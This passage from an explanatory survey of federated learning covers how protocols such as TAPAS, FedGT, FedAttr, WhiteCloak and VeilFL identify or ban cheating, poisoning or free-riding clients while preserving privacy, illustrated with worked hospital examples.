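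The formal definition of identifiable abort compares a protocol with an imaginary trusted party that does the computation for everyone. An attacker may order the trusted party to abort and blame a particular participant. The trusted party obeys only if that participant is corrupt, and then tells all the honest participants who caused the abort. A protocol has identifiable abort if an attacker can achieve no more against it than against the trusted party. An attacker therefore can't stop the computation without exposing a participant it controls, and can't frame an honest one.

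Identifying one culprit per failure is enough. If three of the ten hospitals are corrupt, the others can exclude one after each abort and start again, so the three can spoil at most three attempts. Under ACORN-detect, a single corrupt hospital could spoil every attempt.

To identify a cheater, Ishai and colleagues have each party commit to its input and its random numbers at the start. Each party then broadcasts every message with a proof that it follows from those commitments, so everyone can see whose proof fails. Such checks add a lot of overhead. Cohen, Doerner and colleagues (2023), in *Secure Multiparty Computation with Identifiable Abort from Vindicating Release*, found that guaranteeing that cheaters can be identified still substantially reduced performance.

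The definition also fits phones poorly. Ishai and colleagues describe protocols in which every message arrives before the next step begins, so a party that sends nothing must be at fault. Real networks don't guarantee this. Later work on secure aggregation often still counts every client that drops out as corrupt, which is harmless in a privacy proof but would be a poor basis for a penalty.

### A server that reports a false fault

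Some systems divide the server's job between two organisations, so that neither sees an update unless they collude. In Prio, a client splits each number at random into two shares. The fourth hospital might split its +1 into 9 for server A and −8 for server B. Each server totals its shares, and the two totals add up to the sum of the updates. The servers jointly check that each client's number is valid, but Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh acknowledge that this check works only if both servers carry it out honestly.

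Elsa, a two-server system from 2023, keeps honest clients' updates private even if one server is malicious. But Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou (2026) argue in *TAPAS* that it leaves honest clients open to framing. Suppose server B reports that the fourth hospital's data failed a check. Server A sees the same messages whether the hospital sent B a bad half of its update or B is lying, so it cannot tell which happened. A malicious B could therefore halt the protocol at will, or keep the fourth hospital's data out of the model, while suspicion falls on the hospital. *TAPAS* is a rival to Elsa, but this criticism follows directly from what A can see.

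Their own system, TAPAS, gives the two servers different jobs. It uses the same kind of encryption as Armadillo, which both of them helped to design, but a second server replaces the helpers. With the numbers from the Armadillo example, the main server receives the encrypted updates, 54, 38 and 21, and the second server receives the keys, 50, 31 and 12. The second server passes on only the keys' total, 93, which the main server subtracts from the total of the encrypted updates to get the sum of the updates.

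Each client also gives the main server a commitment to its key and a proof that its update is within the limit. The second server recomputes the commitment from the key it received and sends the main server a hash, or short fingerprint, of the result. If a client committed to one key but sent the second server another, the hashes won't match. The commitments can also be combined, so the main server can check that 93 is the sum of the committed keys.

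A mismatch could still be the fault of the client or of the second server. TAPAS settles this with signatures:

1. Each client signs its message to each server.
2. Before the servers exchange any client data, they compare lists of the clients whose signed messages they hold. Both sign the list of clients that they have in common.
3. If a check later fails for a client on that list, the servers exchange the signed messages they received from it.

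Once a server has signed the list, it can't claim that it never had a valid message from the fourth hospital. If it reports a fault, there are three possible outcomes:

| What the exchange brings out | Who is at fault | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two messages with valid signatures that contradict each other | The hospital | The two signed messages |
| The complaining server has no message with a valid signature | That server | Its signature on the list |
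| Two messages with valid signatures that agree | The complaining server | The two signed messages |

The guarantee begins only when the servers start interacting with each other. A server that wants to exclude the fourth hospital can leave it off its list at step 2 and claim that nothing arrived. The hospital then drops out of the common list, and nobody has a signed message that proves the server wrong. Withheld updates pose the same difficulty, except that here the hospital did send its update and the server is lying.

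TAPAS also assumes that the two servers do not collude, that each client has a registered signing key, and that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. Experts believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers. Clients that cheat or drop out must together make up less than a third of all clients.

Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou report that TAPAS is 93 times faster than Prio and 17.5 times faster than Elsa. Those figures are for the client's computing time, with 100 clients and about 262,000 parameters:

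| | Client | Main server | Second server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prio | 73.4 seconds | 15.0 seconds | 16.7 seconds |
| Elsa | 13.8 seconds | 15.4 seconds | 15.4 seconds |
| TAPAS | 0.8 seconds | 10.2 seconds | 0.5 seconds |

The main server's work falls by only a third. The advantage for clients also shrinks in a small group. With ten clients and about 65,000 parameters, a client needs 0.2 seconds with TAPAS and 0.55 with Elsa. All the tests ran on one machine, so they leave out network delays. The proofs in the fast version of TAPAS show only that an update is below some multiple of the stated maximum.

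Even with perfect evidence, TAPAS identifies only parties that break the protocol, so it would miss a hospital that follows the protocol but trains on poisoned data.

### Testing groups instead of clients

*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) looks for poisoners the way laboratories sometimes look for infections, by testing pooled samples instead of testing everyone separately. It puts clients into overlapping groups and runs secure aggregation within each group, so the server sees one combined model per group. The server tests each combined model for signs of poisoning, works out which clients would explain the pattern of good and bad results, and excludes those clients.

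With ten hospitals, five groups of four are enough to give each hospital a different pair of groups. Suppose again that the tenth hospital sends −20 and the others send +1:

| Group | Hospitals | Sum of updates |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |
| B | 1, 5, 6, 7 | 4 |
| C | 2, 5, 8, 9 | 4 |
| D | 3, 6, 8, 10 | −17 |
| E | 4, 7, 9, 10 | −17 |

Groups A, B and C look normal, which clears hospitals 1 to 9. Only the tenth hospital belongs to D and E and to no other group, so it must be the culprit. The server found it using five sums, without looking at any individual update.

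This works less well with more poisoners. If hospitals 8 and 10 are poisoners, groups C, D and E fail. Hospitals 1 to 7 are cleared, but hospital 9 belongs to C and E, so the results would be the same whether or not it was guilty. If hospitals 1 and 8 are the poisoners, four innocent hospitals remain under suspicion with them. Three poisoners can make all five groups fail, in which case FedGT flags every client. Xhemrishi and colleagues therefore recommend choosing groups so that this is unlikely for the number of attackers the designer expects, although the designer can't control the real number.

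FedGT's group test can also be wrong when the data is non-iid, and the decoding carries over its mistakes. If the tenth hospital is the only one that treats children, its honest update may make groups D and E look odd, and the decoding will point to that hospital as confidently as if it had cheated.

Xhemrishi and colleagues tested FedGT on handwritten digits, small colour photos and pictures of skin lesions. In one set of experiments, 15 clients trained for 30 rounds on the photos while some deliberately mislabelled one class. FedGT identified the attackers with few errors and made the attack much less successful. It did clearly better than a robust aggregation rule based on the geometric median, which works under secure aggregation but does not identify attackers. However, their false alarm rate is lenient because they divide by the number of all clients instead of the number of honest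 ones. If 5 of the 15 clients are malicious and FedGT flags everyone, the false alarm rate is 67%, although every honest client has been accused.

### Subtracting one sum from another

Zhang and colleagues built FedAttr to find clients that had trained a language model on unlicensed, watermarked text. It estimates each client's update separately. If the server had the summed updates for two groups that were identical except that one included a given client, subtracting would give that client's update exactly. That would defeat secure aggregation altogether, so FedAttr compares groups whose other members also differ.

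For each client *i* in each round, the server draws *M* random groups that include the client, each with *N* others, and *M* random groups of *N* that leave it out. It averages the sums of each kind and subtracts:

$$\hat\Delta_i=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}S(U_m)-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}S(V_m)$$

$S(U_m)$ is the sum of the updates in a group that includes the client, and $S(V_m)$ is the sum for a group without it. Suppose a client's update is 6 and four others have updates of 1, 2, 3 and 2. The groups that include the client might be (6, 1, 2) and (6, 3, 2), with sums of 9 and 11 and an average of 10. The groups without it might be (1, 3) and (2, 3), with sums of 4 and 5 and an average of 4.5. The estimate is 10 − 4.5 = 5.5, which is close to 6. The errors cancel out over many draws, so the estimate is right on average. If a draw produces nearly identical groups, the server discards it and draws again.

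The server sends the estimates to the owner of the text, who alone has the key for detecting the watermark. The owner adds each estimate to the shared model and measures how much the watermark score rises. One round gives only a weak signal, so the owner adds up a client's scores over *T* rounds and divides by √*T*. This scaling keeps random noise about the same size as *T* grows, while a real signal increases. The owner flags any client whose result is above 4.

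In the main experiment, ten clients trained a model with 3 billion parameters for five rounds, and three of them used the watermarked text. The experiment was run three times for each pairing of two kinds of watermark with two ways of combining updates. FedAttr caught every offender and made no false accusations in 84 tests of innocent clients. Even if those tests were independent, this result would not rule out a false accusation rate of about 3%. FedAttr was just as accurate with 100 clients, and it added 6.3% to the training time.

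FedAttr did worse when the data were very uneven. In a strongly non-iid test it caught only 67% of offenders, and in a more extreme one it flagged 11% of innocent clients. Using two groups of each kind instead of five raised the false accusation rate to 29%, because the estimates became too noisy.

Longer training could also push innocent clients over the threshold. Their average scores stayed within 1.2 of zero in each round. If an innocent client's score really averaged 1.2, its combined result would be 1.2 × √5 = 2.7 after five rounds but 4.2 after twelve, above the threshold of 4. Zhang and colleagues' proof that errors are rare requires a threshold high enough to rule this out, so one that suits five rounds may be too low for fifty.

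FedAttr also assumes that clients follow the protocol and don't try to hide what they did. That may be reasonable for a company that misread a licence, but a poisoner probably wouldn't cooperate.

### What honest clients give away

With ACORN, the server learns the sum of the updates and that each one is within the limit. The proofs reveal nothing else, so an honest client gives away little more than it would under ordinary secure aggregation.

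TAPAS reveals just as little while nobody complains. After a complaint, the servers exchange the client's signed messages, one containing the encrypted update and the other the key. A server that holds both the encrypted update, 54, and the key, 50, can subtract to get the update, 4. As the paper describes the procedure, a malicious server could therefore make a false complaint to read an honest hospital's update. The other server could prove that the complaint was false, but the hospital would already have lost its privacy. A third party could avoid this by examining both messages and telling the servers only who was at fault, but the hospitals would have to trust it.

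FedGT reveals the sum of each group's updates to the server, which can combine these sums. Xhemrishi and colleagues measure the resulting loss of privacy by the smallest number of clients whose summed updates the server can isolate this way. In the five-group layout that number is four, so the hospitals get the privacy of secure aggregation among four clients instead of ten.

Excluding a suspect can reveal more than this measure allows for. Each hospital is in two groups, so the server can add the five sums and halve the result to get the total for all ten: (4 + 4 + 4 − 17 − 17) / 2 = −11. If it then securely adds up the same round's updates without the tenth hospital, it gets 9. The difference, −20, is the tenth hospital's update. If the test wrongly accused that hospital, the server has exposed an honest participant's update. To avoid this, the server could discard the round and exclude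 the suspect starting with the next one, when every hospital has a new update.

FedAttr weakens privacy the most. The owner of the text, who need not belong to the federation, receives an estimate of every client's update, including those of innocent clients. Zhang and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much one estimate reveals. The limit falls as the groups get larger, but it assumes iid data. In their main experiment, according to their formula, an estimate is off by about as much as a typical client's update differs from the average. A single estimate is therefore quite imprecise, but the owner gets a new one for each client every round.

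The server learns far more than the owner because it sees the sums used to make the estimates. In the small example, it knows that one group without the client, (1, 3), adds up to 4. If another draw gives it the sum for (6, 1, 3), which is 10, it can subtract to get exactly 6. Estimating all ten clients' updates takes 100 sums per round, and ten independent sums are enough to solve for them, so an inquisitive server could almost certainly recover every update. The proved limit does not cover this because it applies only to the finished estimates. The same is true with 100 clients, where testing everyone takes 1,000 sums. If the server tested only one or two of the 100, it would have far too few equations to solve for the rest, but it would first need some other reason to suspect the ones it tested.

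## Can participants be anonymous and still accountable?

TAPAS can settle a dispute only because each client has a registered signing key, so the servers know who took part even though they can't see the updates. But taking part can itself be sensitive. In *AnoFel*, Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi (2023) give the example of models trained on data about rare diseases or sexual abuse, where joining implies that a person is ill or a victim. The ten hospitals already know who belongs to their project, but a hospital that trains only after an outbreak would reveal each outbreak by joining a round.

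Secure aggregation protocols usually identify clients to prevent impersonation and Sybil attacks, in which one party runs many false identities. Anonymous credentials are another way to admit only genuine clients. An issuer checks each client's identity and gives it a signed token. The client can then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it holds a valid token without revealing which one. In each round, it uses a new pseudonym that nobody can link to the previous one.

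A ban is useless if the banned participant can return under a new client number. If a hospital sends an oversized update as client 40, the server can ban client 40, but the hospital comes back in the next round as client 70. Two systems from 2026 address this. WhiteCloak bans repeat offenders without identifying them, and VeilFL identifies them after a set number of faults.

### Banning a client without learning its name

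*WhiteCloak* (Lu, Cui and Lu, 2026) adds anonymity to ACORN, a protocol in which clients prove that their hidden updates are within a size limit. Each client registers once with an issuer, which records a unique ID for it and signs a commitment to that ID. In every round, the client puts its ID and a new random number through a scrambling function to get a pseudonym. It sends the server the pseudonym and the random number, but not the ID.

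As a toy version of the function, multiply the ID by the random number and keep the remainder after dividing by 101. A client with ID 37 that draws 12 gets 444, which leaves 40, so its pseudonym is 40. If its update fails the size check, the server puts the pair (40, 12) on a blacklist. In the next round the client draws 21 and appears as 70. But the server now admits only clients that can prove that their ID times 12 does *not* leave 40. A client with ID 52 can prove this, because 624 leaves 18. Client 37 can't, whatever pseudonym it is using. (Anyone could work back from 40 and 12 to 37 in the toy version, which the real function prevents.)

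Each client proves that the issuer signed its ID, that its pseudonym comes from that ID, and that no pair on the blacklist comes from it. A further proof shows that the same hidden ID appears in all three, since a cheater could otherwise borrow a clean ID for the blacklist check. *SNARKBlock* (Rosenberg, Maller and Miers, 2021) introduced the technique for blocking abusive users across social media platforms.

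The server also has to remove the bad update from the sum, along with the masks that the offender has in common with other clients. Honest clients help rebuild those masks from secret shares, as they would for a client that dropped out. This is simple if clients agree on new masks in every round, because the offender's update and masks then carry the same pseudonym. Some protocols save time by reusing the secrets behind the masks for many rounds. The server might then know that client 70 sent the bad update, while the matching masks are under the offender's pseudonym from the first round, such as 15.

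WhiteCloak finds the offender's masks by elimination. Each honest client proves that its first-round pseudonym and its current one share an ID, and that the current one isn't among the offenders. The offender can't prove this, so the server removes the masks of whichever first-round pseudonym is left over. The proof links two pseudonyms of every honest client, so clients should set up new masks afterwards. In an alternative version, each client creates an extra pseudonym only for this proof, and the server can't connect the client's first-round pseudonym to its update. In either version, an honest client that disconnects before giving the proof looks like the offender at this step.

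With 500 clients and 25 on the blacklist, WhiteCloak adds 1.42 seconds per client per round, of which 0.76 seconds go to the blacklist and 0.66 to removing bad updates. Lu and colleagues' text gives the extra communication as 0.03 KB per client, but their abstract and results table give 35.68 KB. That is about 0.03 MB, so the text probably has the wrong unit. The overhead barely depends on the size of the model:

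| Parameters | ACORN | With WhiteCloak |
|---|---|---|
| 19,000 | 6.65 seconds | 8.07 seconds |
| 818,000 | 519.92 seconds | 521.69 seconds |

These tests ran on a desktop computer. The proof takes longer as more offenders join the blacklist in a round, but clients can reuse their proofs about entries from earlier rounds.

### Second chances and appeals

WhiteCloak's blacklist has *q* levels, and a client is banned only when it reaches level *q*. A client's pair goes on level 1 after one offence, level 2 after two, and so on. In one test with *q* = 2, the server caught five clients in one round and put them all on level 1. It later caught five clients, one of which it had caught before, and it moved that client to level 2 and banned it.

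A threshold like this protects honest clients from occasional errors. If the system wrongly flags an honest client in 1% of rounds, independently each time, the client has a 63% chance of at least one flag over 100 rounds but only an 8% chance of three or more. The threshold gives much less protection to a client whose software fails in every round.

A client can also appeal by resubmitting its original proof with the hash of it filed at the time. The server rechecks the proof and, if it is valid, lifts the ban. This corrects the server's mistakes, but it can't help a hospital whose faulty software sent an invalid proof. That hospital would have to wait for its ban to expire, which can happen after a set time if it commits no further offences.

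Lifting bans may take a lot of computation. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ShadowBlock*, a rival design, point out that removing one entry from a SNARKBlock blacklist forces all remaining users to prove again that they aren't on it. WhiteCloak divides its blacklist by round, so clients might need to redo the proof only for the part that changed, but Lu and colleagues don't report how much computation this takes.

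### Counting faults before asking for a name

*VeilFL* (Mishra, Abidin and Preneel, 2026) uses two servers, called aggregators. Each receives one share of every update, as in Prio, and together they run PINE, an existing check that tests whether the hidden update is within a size limit. Each client has a credential tied to a secret number *u*, which the client never shows to the issuer.

A client's pseudonym in a given round is

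$$N = \hat g^{\,u}$$

where everyone calculates the base $\hat g$ from the details of the round. In a toy version that keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23, a client with the secret 3 gets 4³ = 64, which leaves 18, in a round with base 4. In a round with base 9 it gets 9³ = 729, which leaves 16. With numbers of realistic size, nobody can tell that 18 and 16 belong to the same client.

A client can't choose its pseudonym within a round, so if it sends two different updates, both carry the same one. The aggregators notice this and drop both. WhiteCloak's three proofs don't prevent a client from sending two updates, because it could draw two random numbers and appear as two clients.

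Every VeilFL submission also contains an encrypted tracing handle. The handle is a fixed base raised to the power *u*, so with a base of 2, this client's handle is 2³ = 8. The client proves that its credential, pseudonym and encrypted handle all use the same secret, so it can't submit another client's handle.

In VeilFL, a client's handle stays encrypted unless a public log confirms one of two faults, an update that PINE rejects or a duplicate. A tracing committee then decrypts the handle. No member holds the whole key, so a set number of them, such as two out of three, must cooperate to decrypt it. The handle stays the same from round to round, so the log can be used to count a client's faults without revealing which client it is.

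Suppose that the ten hospitals set the threshold *q* at 3 and the following happens:

| Round | Fault | Pseudonym | Handle | Faults under that handle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Update too large | 18 | 8 | 1 |
| 9 | Two different updates | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| 12 | Update too large | 2 | 13 | 1 |
| 20 | Update too large | 6 | 8 | 3 |

After round 12, the hospitals know that one member has committed two faults and another has committed one, but not which members they are. After round 20, handle 8 has three faults, so a separate identification committee is allowed to act. Its members check the log, then jointly raise the handle to a secret power that none of them knows in full. If the power is 7, then 8⁷ leaves a remainder of 12. The issuer looks up 12 in its private directory and finds that it belongs to the tenth hospital.

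The hospital with handle 13 remains anonymous. Even someone who knows both 8 and 12 still can't link the tenth hospital's accepted updates to it. Its faults don't expire unless the hospitals adopt a new policy, which restarts the count.

In VeilFL, preparing a submission takes a median of 2.11 milliseconds. Verifying one takes 3.01 milliseconds, or 1.86 per submission in batches of 1,000. The public part of a submission is 608 bytes, and VeilFL adds 1,248 bytes in total across the messages to the two aggregators. With a committee of nine, five of whom must cooperate, each opening step takes less than 4.3 milliseconds. These timings leave out PINE, network delays and training, so they aren't directly comparable with WhiteCloak's, which include rebuilding masks. VeilFL has no masks to rebuild because its clients don't share any with one another.

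### Who could frame an honest client

The two systems rely on different people behaving properly:

| | WhiteCloak | VeilFL |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | One, which follows the protocol | Two, which follow the protocol and don't collude |
| Other trusted parties | The issuer | The issuer, the log and enough members of each committee |
| Faults | Oversized update, or masks that don't match other clients' | Update that both aggregators reject, or a duplicate |
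| After *q* faults | Ban without a name | Name, with the penalty left to the group |

In both systems, a malicious client can't frame an honest one, because creating a submission that counts against the honest client requires that client's secret. Servers are harder to guard against. A dishonest WhiteCloak server could blacklist any pseudonym it receives. Lu and colleagues outline a remedy in which the issuer, server and clients jointly record every check, so that a client could show that its proof was valid, but they leave the full design to later work.

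In VeilFL, both aggregators must sign a rejection, so one dishonest aggregator can't frame a client alone. If both lied, they could reject three of an honest hospital's valid updates and reveal its identity. Nobody else could detect the lie from the log, because repeating the check requires the private messages that the hospital sent to the aggregators. Duplicate submissions are better evidence, because anyone can verify that two different submissions share a pseudonym, and only someone with the client's secret could have produced them. Mishra and colleagues exclude malicious or colluding aggregators from their security model, along with a malicious issuer or log.

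WhiteCloak's issuer could break a client's anonymity, because it records the IDs at registration and the server broadcasts the blacklist. An issuer that kept its records could try each ID with the random number 12 until one gave 40, which would identify client 37. It could also sign a new credential for that ID and misbehave in the client's name. VeilFL's issuer never learns *u*, so it can't calculate a client's pseudonyms.

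As in ACORN, a poisoner whose updates stay within the size limit commits no fault under VeilFL's rules. Even if the hospitals later found a backdoor and somehow knew which submission had caused it, VeilFL's committees wouldn't open that submission, because a backdoor isn't a recognised fault.

VeilFL's security model also does not cover Sybil registration or clients that share credentials voluntarily. With *q* = 3, an attacker who registered 20 false hospitals could commit 40 faults before any of them was identified. Neither system hides network addresses on its own, so clients would also need a tool such as Tor.

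### Should anyone be able to unmask a participant?

Mishra and colleagues argue for identifying clients in stages, because an update can exceed the size limit by accident. Naming a client after one such update may be too harsh, while a permanent pseudonym would make all its ordinary participation traceable. Waiting to identify a client does little harm, because the aggregators have already kept each faulty update out of the sum.

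A system that can unmask a participant who misbehaves can unmask any participant, including one who has done nothing wrong. Tsang, Au and colleagues (2008), in *PEREA*, object to giving any trusted party this power because users must rely on it to judge them fairly and to resist bribery and coercion. That may be too much to ask of whistleblowers, activists or journalists in countries that restrict the press.

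VeilFL splits the power to identify participants between two committees, but it relies on their honest members, rather than on the mathematics, to enforce the threshold of three faults by refusing to cooperate too early. Two corrupt members of a three-member tracing committee could secretly decrypt the handles of accepted updates and link everything a hospital had submitted under the current policy. Two corrupt members of a similar identification committee could then convert the hospital's handle into the form used in the directory, and anyone with access to the directory could look up the hospital's name.

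*PAPR* (Brorsson, David and colleagues, 2023) offers a partial answer with credentials that let outside auditors check whether an authority has unmasked a user. This discourages mass surveillance by making it visible, but it doesn't restore anonymity to users who have already been unmasked.

Other designs impose penalties without giving anyone the power to unmask users. In PEREA, by Tsang and colleagues, users prove that none of their last few visits is on a blacklist, so the server has to notice misconduct before the user has made a set number of further visits, such as ten. *zk-promises* (Shih, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) allows more elaborate rules, including three strikes, probation and temporary bans. Each user keeps a private record of their standing and must regularly prove that they have applied any penalties moderators have posted. In realistic scenarios, the user needs less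 than a second to log in and the server needs less than 4 milliseconds to verify the login. Both systems were designed with websites such as Wikipedia in mind, where moderators can read an offending edit. Federated learning would still need some way to tell that a hidden update was bad.

A three-strikes rule therefore doesn't require names if the only penalty is exclusion. The ten hospitals might still want names, because they can't enforce a contract against an anonymous member or phone it to ask whether it has mixed up its units. For people contributing data about abuse or a rare disease, a ban without a name would usually be enough, and a committee able to identify them would be a constant risk to them.

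## How are unproductive participants found?

A client that does no training breaks none of the rules that WhiteCloak and VeilFL enforce. An update of zero is within any size limit, so both systems would accept it every round, and secure aggregation would keep the server from seeing that it was zero.

Lin, Du and Liu (2019), who were the first to study the problem in *Free-riders in Federated Learning*, suggest that a free rider may lack suitable data, worry about privacy or want to save computing power. Commercial rivals also have a reason to avoid helping each other. Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, cite MELLODDY, a drug-discovery project in which competing pharmaceutical companies trained models together. A company in such a project could take the shared model and give its rivals nothing.

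### Passing off a copy as work

The simplest free rider sends back the model it received. Suppose a parameter starts at 0 and every honest client's training moves it to 10. With ten honest clients, the average reaches 10 in one round. If one of the ten is a free rider, the average is 9 after the first round, 9.9 after the second and 9.99 after the third. The free rider slows training slightly, but the model still converges to the same result.

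*Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi, 2021) proves a general version of this. Under simplifying assumptions about how models learn, training with free riders converges on average to the model that the honest clients would have produced alone. The random variation around that model grows with the number of examples the free riders claim, because federated averaging weights clients by their number of examples. In the example, if the free rider claimed as much data as the other nine clients together, the parameter would reach only 5, 7.5 and 8.75 in the first three rounds. A free rider that claims fewer examples therefore does less damage and is harder to notice.

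A server that sees individual updates can easily spot an exact copy of its own model, so a careful free rider disguises the copy. In an attack described by Fraboni and colleagues, the free rider adds random noise that resembles the noise in honest training. In the "delta weights" attack described by Lin and colleagues, the free rider submits the difference between the last two shared models. Suppose a parameter rose from 2.0 to 2.9 in the last round. The free rider sends +0.9, which falls within the range of +0.6 to +1.1 sent by the honest hospitals.

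Outlier checks fail when a free rider submits a fake update that is essentially the average of last round's honest ones. An honest participant with unusual data, such as a children's hospital, would stand out more. Testing whether the update harms accuracy doesn't help much either, because honest updates change little from one round to the next. Two free riders using this method would send identical updates, but they can hide the match by adding a little noise.

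### Anomaly detection on updates

Lin and colleagues first tried an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. A network trained on mostly honest updates should reconstruct a fake one badly. In a test with 100 clients, the one free rider sent random numbers, and the autoencoder reconstructed that update better than any other client's. The numbers varied less than honest updates did, which probably made them easier to reproduce.

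A more complex detector, DAGMM, also models what typical updates look like, and it caught the random numbers. It missed delta weights when the server scaled down the average update before applying it. The difference between two shared models was then much smaller than an honest update, and its values were less spread out. Lin and colleagues added the standard deviation of each update's values to the detector's inputs, and the resulting detector, STD-DAGMM, caught most free riders in their tests.

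STD-DAGMM did worse in later tests. *FRIDA* (Recasens, Horváth and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 100 clients with similar data, using three ways of faking updates. Detectors were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses offenders or accuses innocent clients. STD-DAGMM scored between 0.29 and 0.71 with 10 free riders, and at most 0.05 with 40. Anomaly detection relies on fakes being rare, so it works poorly when 40 of 100 updates are similar fakes.

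### Testing for traces of training

FRIDA turns the information that updates leak into a test, using attacks that researchers developed to extract private data.

The first kind of attack is membership inference, which determines whether a model was trained on a particular example. In each round, the server sends every client the same 100 labelled examples, called canaries, to train on after their own data. The server then either measures how well each client's model handles the canaries, or compares the direction of the client's update with the directions in which the canaries would push the model and those in which similar, held-back examples would push it. If the update matches both sets equally well, the client probably didn't train on the canaries.

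The second kind, property inference, estimates the mix of labels in a client's data from the last layer of its update. Honest clients' estimated mixes should all vary from round to round by about the same amount. FRIDA also checks whether a client's estimated mix is a simple blend of the whole group's mix and an even mix of labels, which tends to happen when the client builds its update from old shared models and noise.

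Recasens and colleagues tested these methods on eight clients, one of which was a free rider that scaled its fake updates to look like honest ones. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos in ten categories, and CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred categories. Flagging all eight clients would score 0.22.

| Clients' data | Canary accuracy | Canary direction | Label mix over time | Label mix as a blend | Size of update only |
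|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, similar | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10, different | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10, very different | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-100, similar | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-100, different | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-100, very different | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

FRIDA helps most when clients hold similar data, where a good fake is hardest to tell from an honest update by its size. When the data differ a lot, both canary tests do worse than measuring the size of the update. With 100 clients and similar data, the direction test scored between 0.90 and 0.97 even with 40 free riders, because it judges each client separately.

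The other tests compare clients with one another and flag any client whose score is more than one standard deviation from the group's average. Almost every group has a client that far from the average, so the rule will flag at least one client in nearly every round, even if all of them are honest. The eight-client tests always included one or two free riders, so they do not measure how often the rule flags someone in an entirely honest group. A stricter threshold would reduce false positives but miss more offenders.

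A free rider with computing power but no data could also adapt by training only on the canaries. When Recasens and colleagues tried this, the free rider passed the direction test but could still be detected from its results on the canaries.

Detection is also harder when clients protect themselves with differential privacy, which here means adding random noise to their training so that no single example has much influence on the update. The noise lowered both canary tests' scores to 0.25 or less, about what a detector would get by accusing everybody. Both label tests still scored at least 0.97 against one kind of fake update, but the blend test fell to between 0.16 and 0.39 against the noisy version of delta weights. Recasens and colleagues' conclusion that the label tests remain reliable under such noise therefore doesn't hold for every kind of fake update.

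All four tests require the server to see individual updates. The researchers propose splitting the work between two servers, so that the one inspecting updates does not know who sent them. The hospitals would have to trust the two servers not to collude, as in TAPAS.

### Clients who stop working halfway

A hospital may train honestly for ten rounds and then stop, perhaps because its budget has run out. An existing detector, WEF-defense, is poor at catching this. Each client reports how often each weight in the next-to-last layer changed by more than the average amount during local training. The server adds up these counts over all rounds, so the honest counts from early rounds hide the fake ones from later rounds.

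Nakamura (2026), in *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns*, judges each round separately. The server knows the old shared models, so it can work out the counts of above-average changes per weight that a client would report if it had copied the last change. Suppose a layer's four weights changed by 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0 in the last round. The average is 0.2, so a copier would report above-average changes for only the first and third weights. If clients train in five steps, its counts would be 5, 0, 5, 0.

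The server compares this pattern with each client's report:

$$\text{similarity}=\frac{\text{cosine of the angle between the two patterns}}{\text{distance between them}}$$

A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.

| Client | Reported counts | Similarity to a copier |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised copier | 5, 0, 4, 1 | 0.69 |
| Honest client | 4, 1, 3, 2 | 0.29 |

In S2-WEF, the server also scores how far each client's counts are from everyone else's, which catches free riders that send noise. It then sorts clients into two groups using both scores. If the groups are clearly separate, it treats the one further from the typical client as suspect, but flags that group only if at least half of its members exceed the threshold for one of the scores. The method assumes that free riders are a minority.

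Nakamura's tests used ten clients, one of which stopped training after the second round. S2-WEF had an average F1 score of at least 0.90 in 39 of 40 combinations of dataset, data distribution and attack, and 0.86 in the other. WEF-defense, even without the accumulated counts, never caught the free rider in four of the 40 combinations. S2-WEF also scored above 0.95 when a different client was the free rider in each round and when four of the ten clients were free riders.

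S2-WEF's weakness appeared in Nakamura's tests with no free riders, where it wrongly flagged 8.8% of clients per round on a dataset of personal incomes and 9.7% on the colour photos. With ten clients, that is nearly one false accusation per round. With a free rider present, it made about one false accusation for every 27 correct ones on the photos and one for every ten or eleven on the incomes. With no real offender to find, the grouping step sometimes picks out an honest client that happens to look odd.

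If S2-WEF flags an update, the server leaves it out for that round but still sends the client the next model. When every client was honest, mistaken exclusions lowered accuracy on the photos by only 0.2 percentage points. False flags would matter much more if the hospitals treated each one as a breach of contract.

Participants also report their own counts. Nakamura acknowledges that a free rider could learn what honest counts look like and fake them, and suggests choosing the layer at random to make this harder.

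### An honest client with little data

Suppose the tenth hospital is a small clinic with 50 records that trains as agreed. It takes few training steps, so its update may be small, and a detector that measures size or spread could wrongly flag the clinic as a copier.

With FRIDA's canaries, the clinic should pass the direction test, because the 100 canaries would make up most of its training data. It might fail the canary accuracy test. That test caught the free rider that trained only on canaries because its results differed from those of clients that had also trained on plenty of their own data, and the clinic's results would look much like the free rider's. The label tests could flag the clinic if its 50 records had an unusual mix of labels. Recasens and colleagues gave every client 4,000 examples, so their results don't show whether the clinic would pass any of these tests.

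Under S2-WEF, the outcome depends on how the federation sets the amount of training. If every client takes the same number of steps, the clinic's counts have the same range as the others'. If every client makes the same number of passes over its own data, the clinic takes fewer steps and reports lower counts, which makes it look unusual. In one of Nakamura's five runs on the income data, S2-WEF repeatedly flagged an honest client whose counts happened to resemble a copier's, which produced the only score below 0.90.

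### What a client is worth

Contribution evaluation gives every client a score instead of sorting clients into honest and dishonest. Let *v*(*S*) be the value of the model that a group *S* of clients would train, for example its gain in accuracy. The leave-one-out value of client *i* is what the full group *N* would lose without it:

$$\mathrm{LOO}(i)=v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})$$

Suppose clients A and B hold similar data and C contributes nothing:

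| Group | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| A, or A and C | 60 |
| B, or B and C | 60 |
| C | 0 |
| A and B, or all three | 80 |

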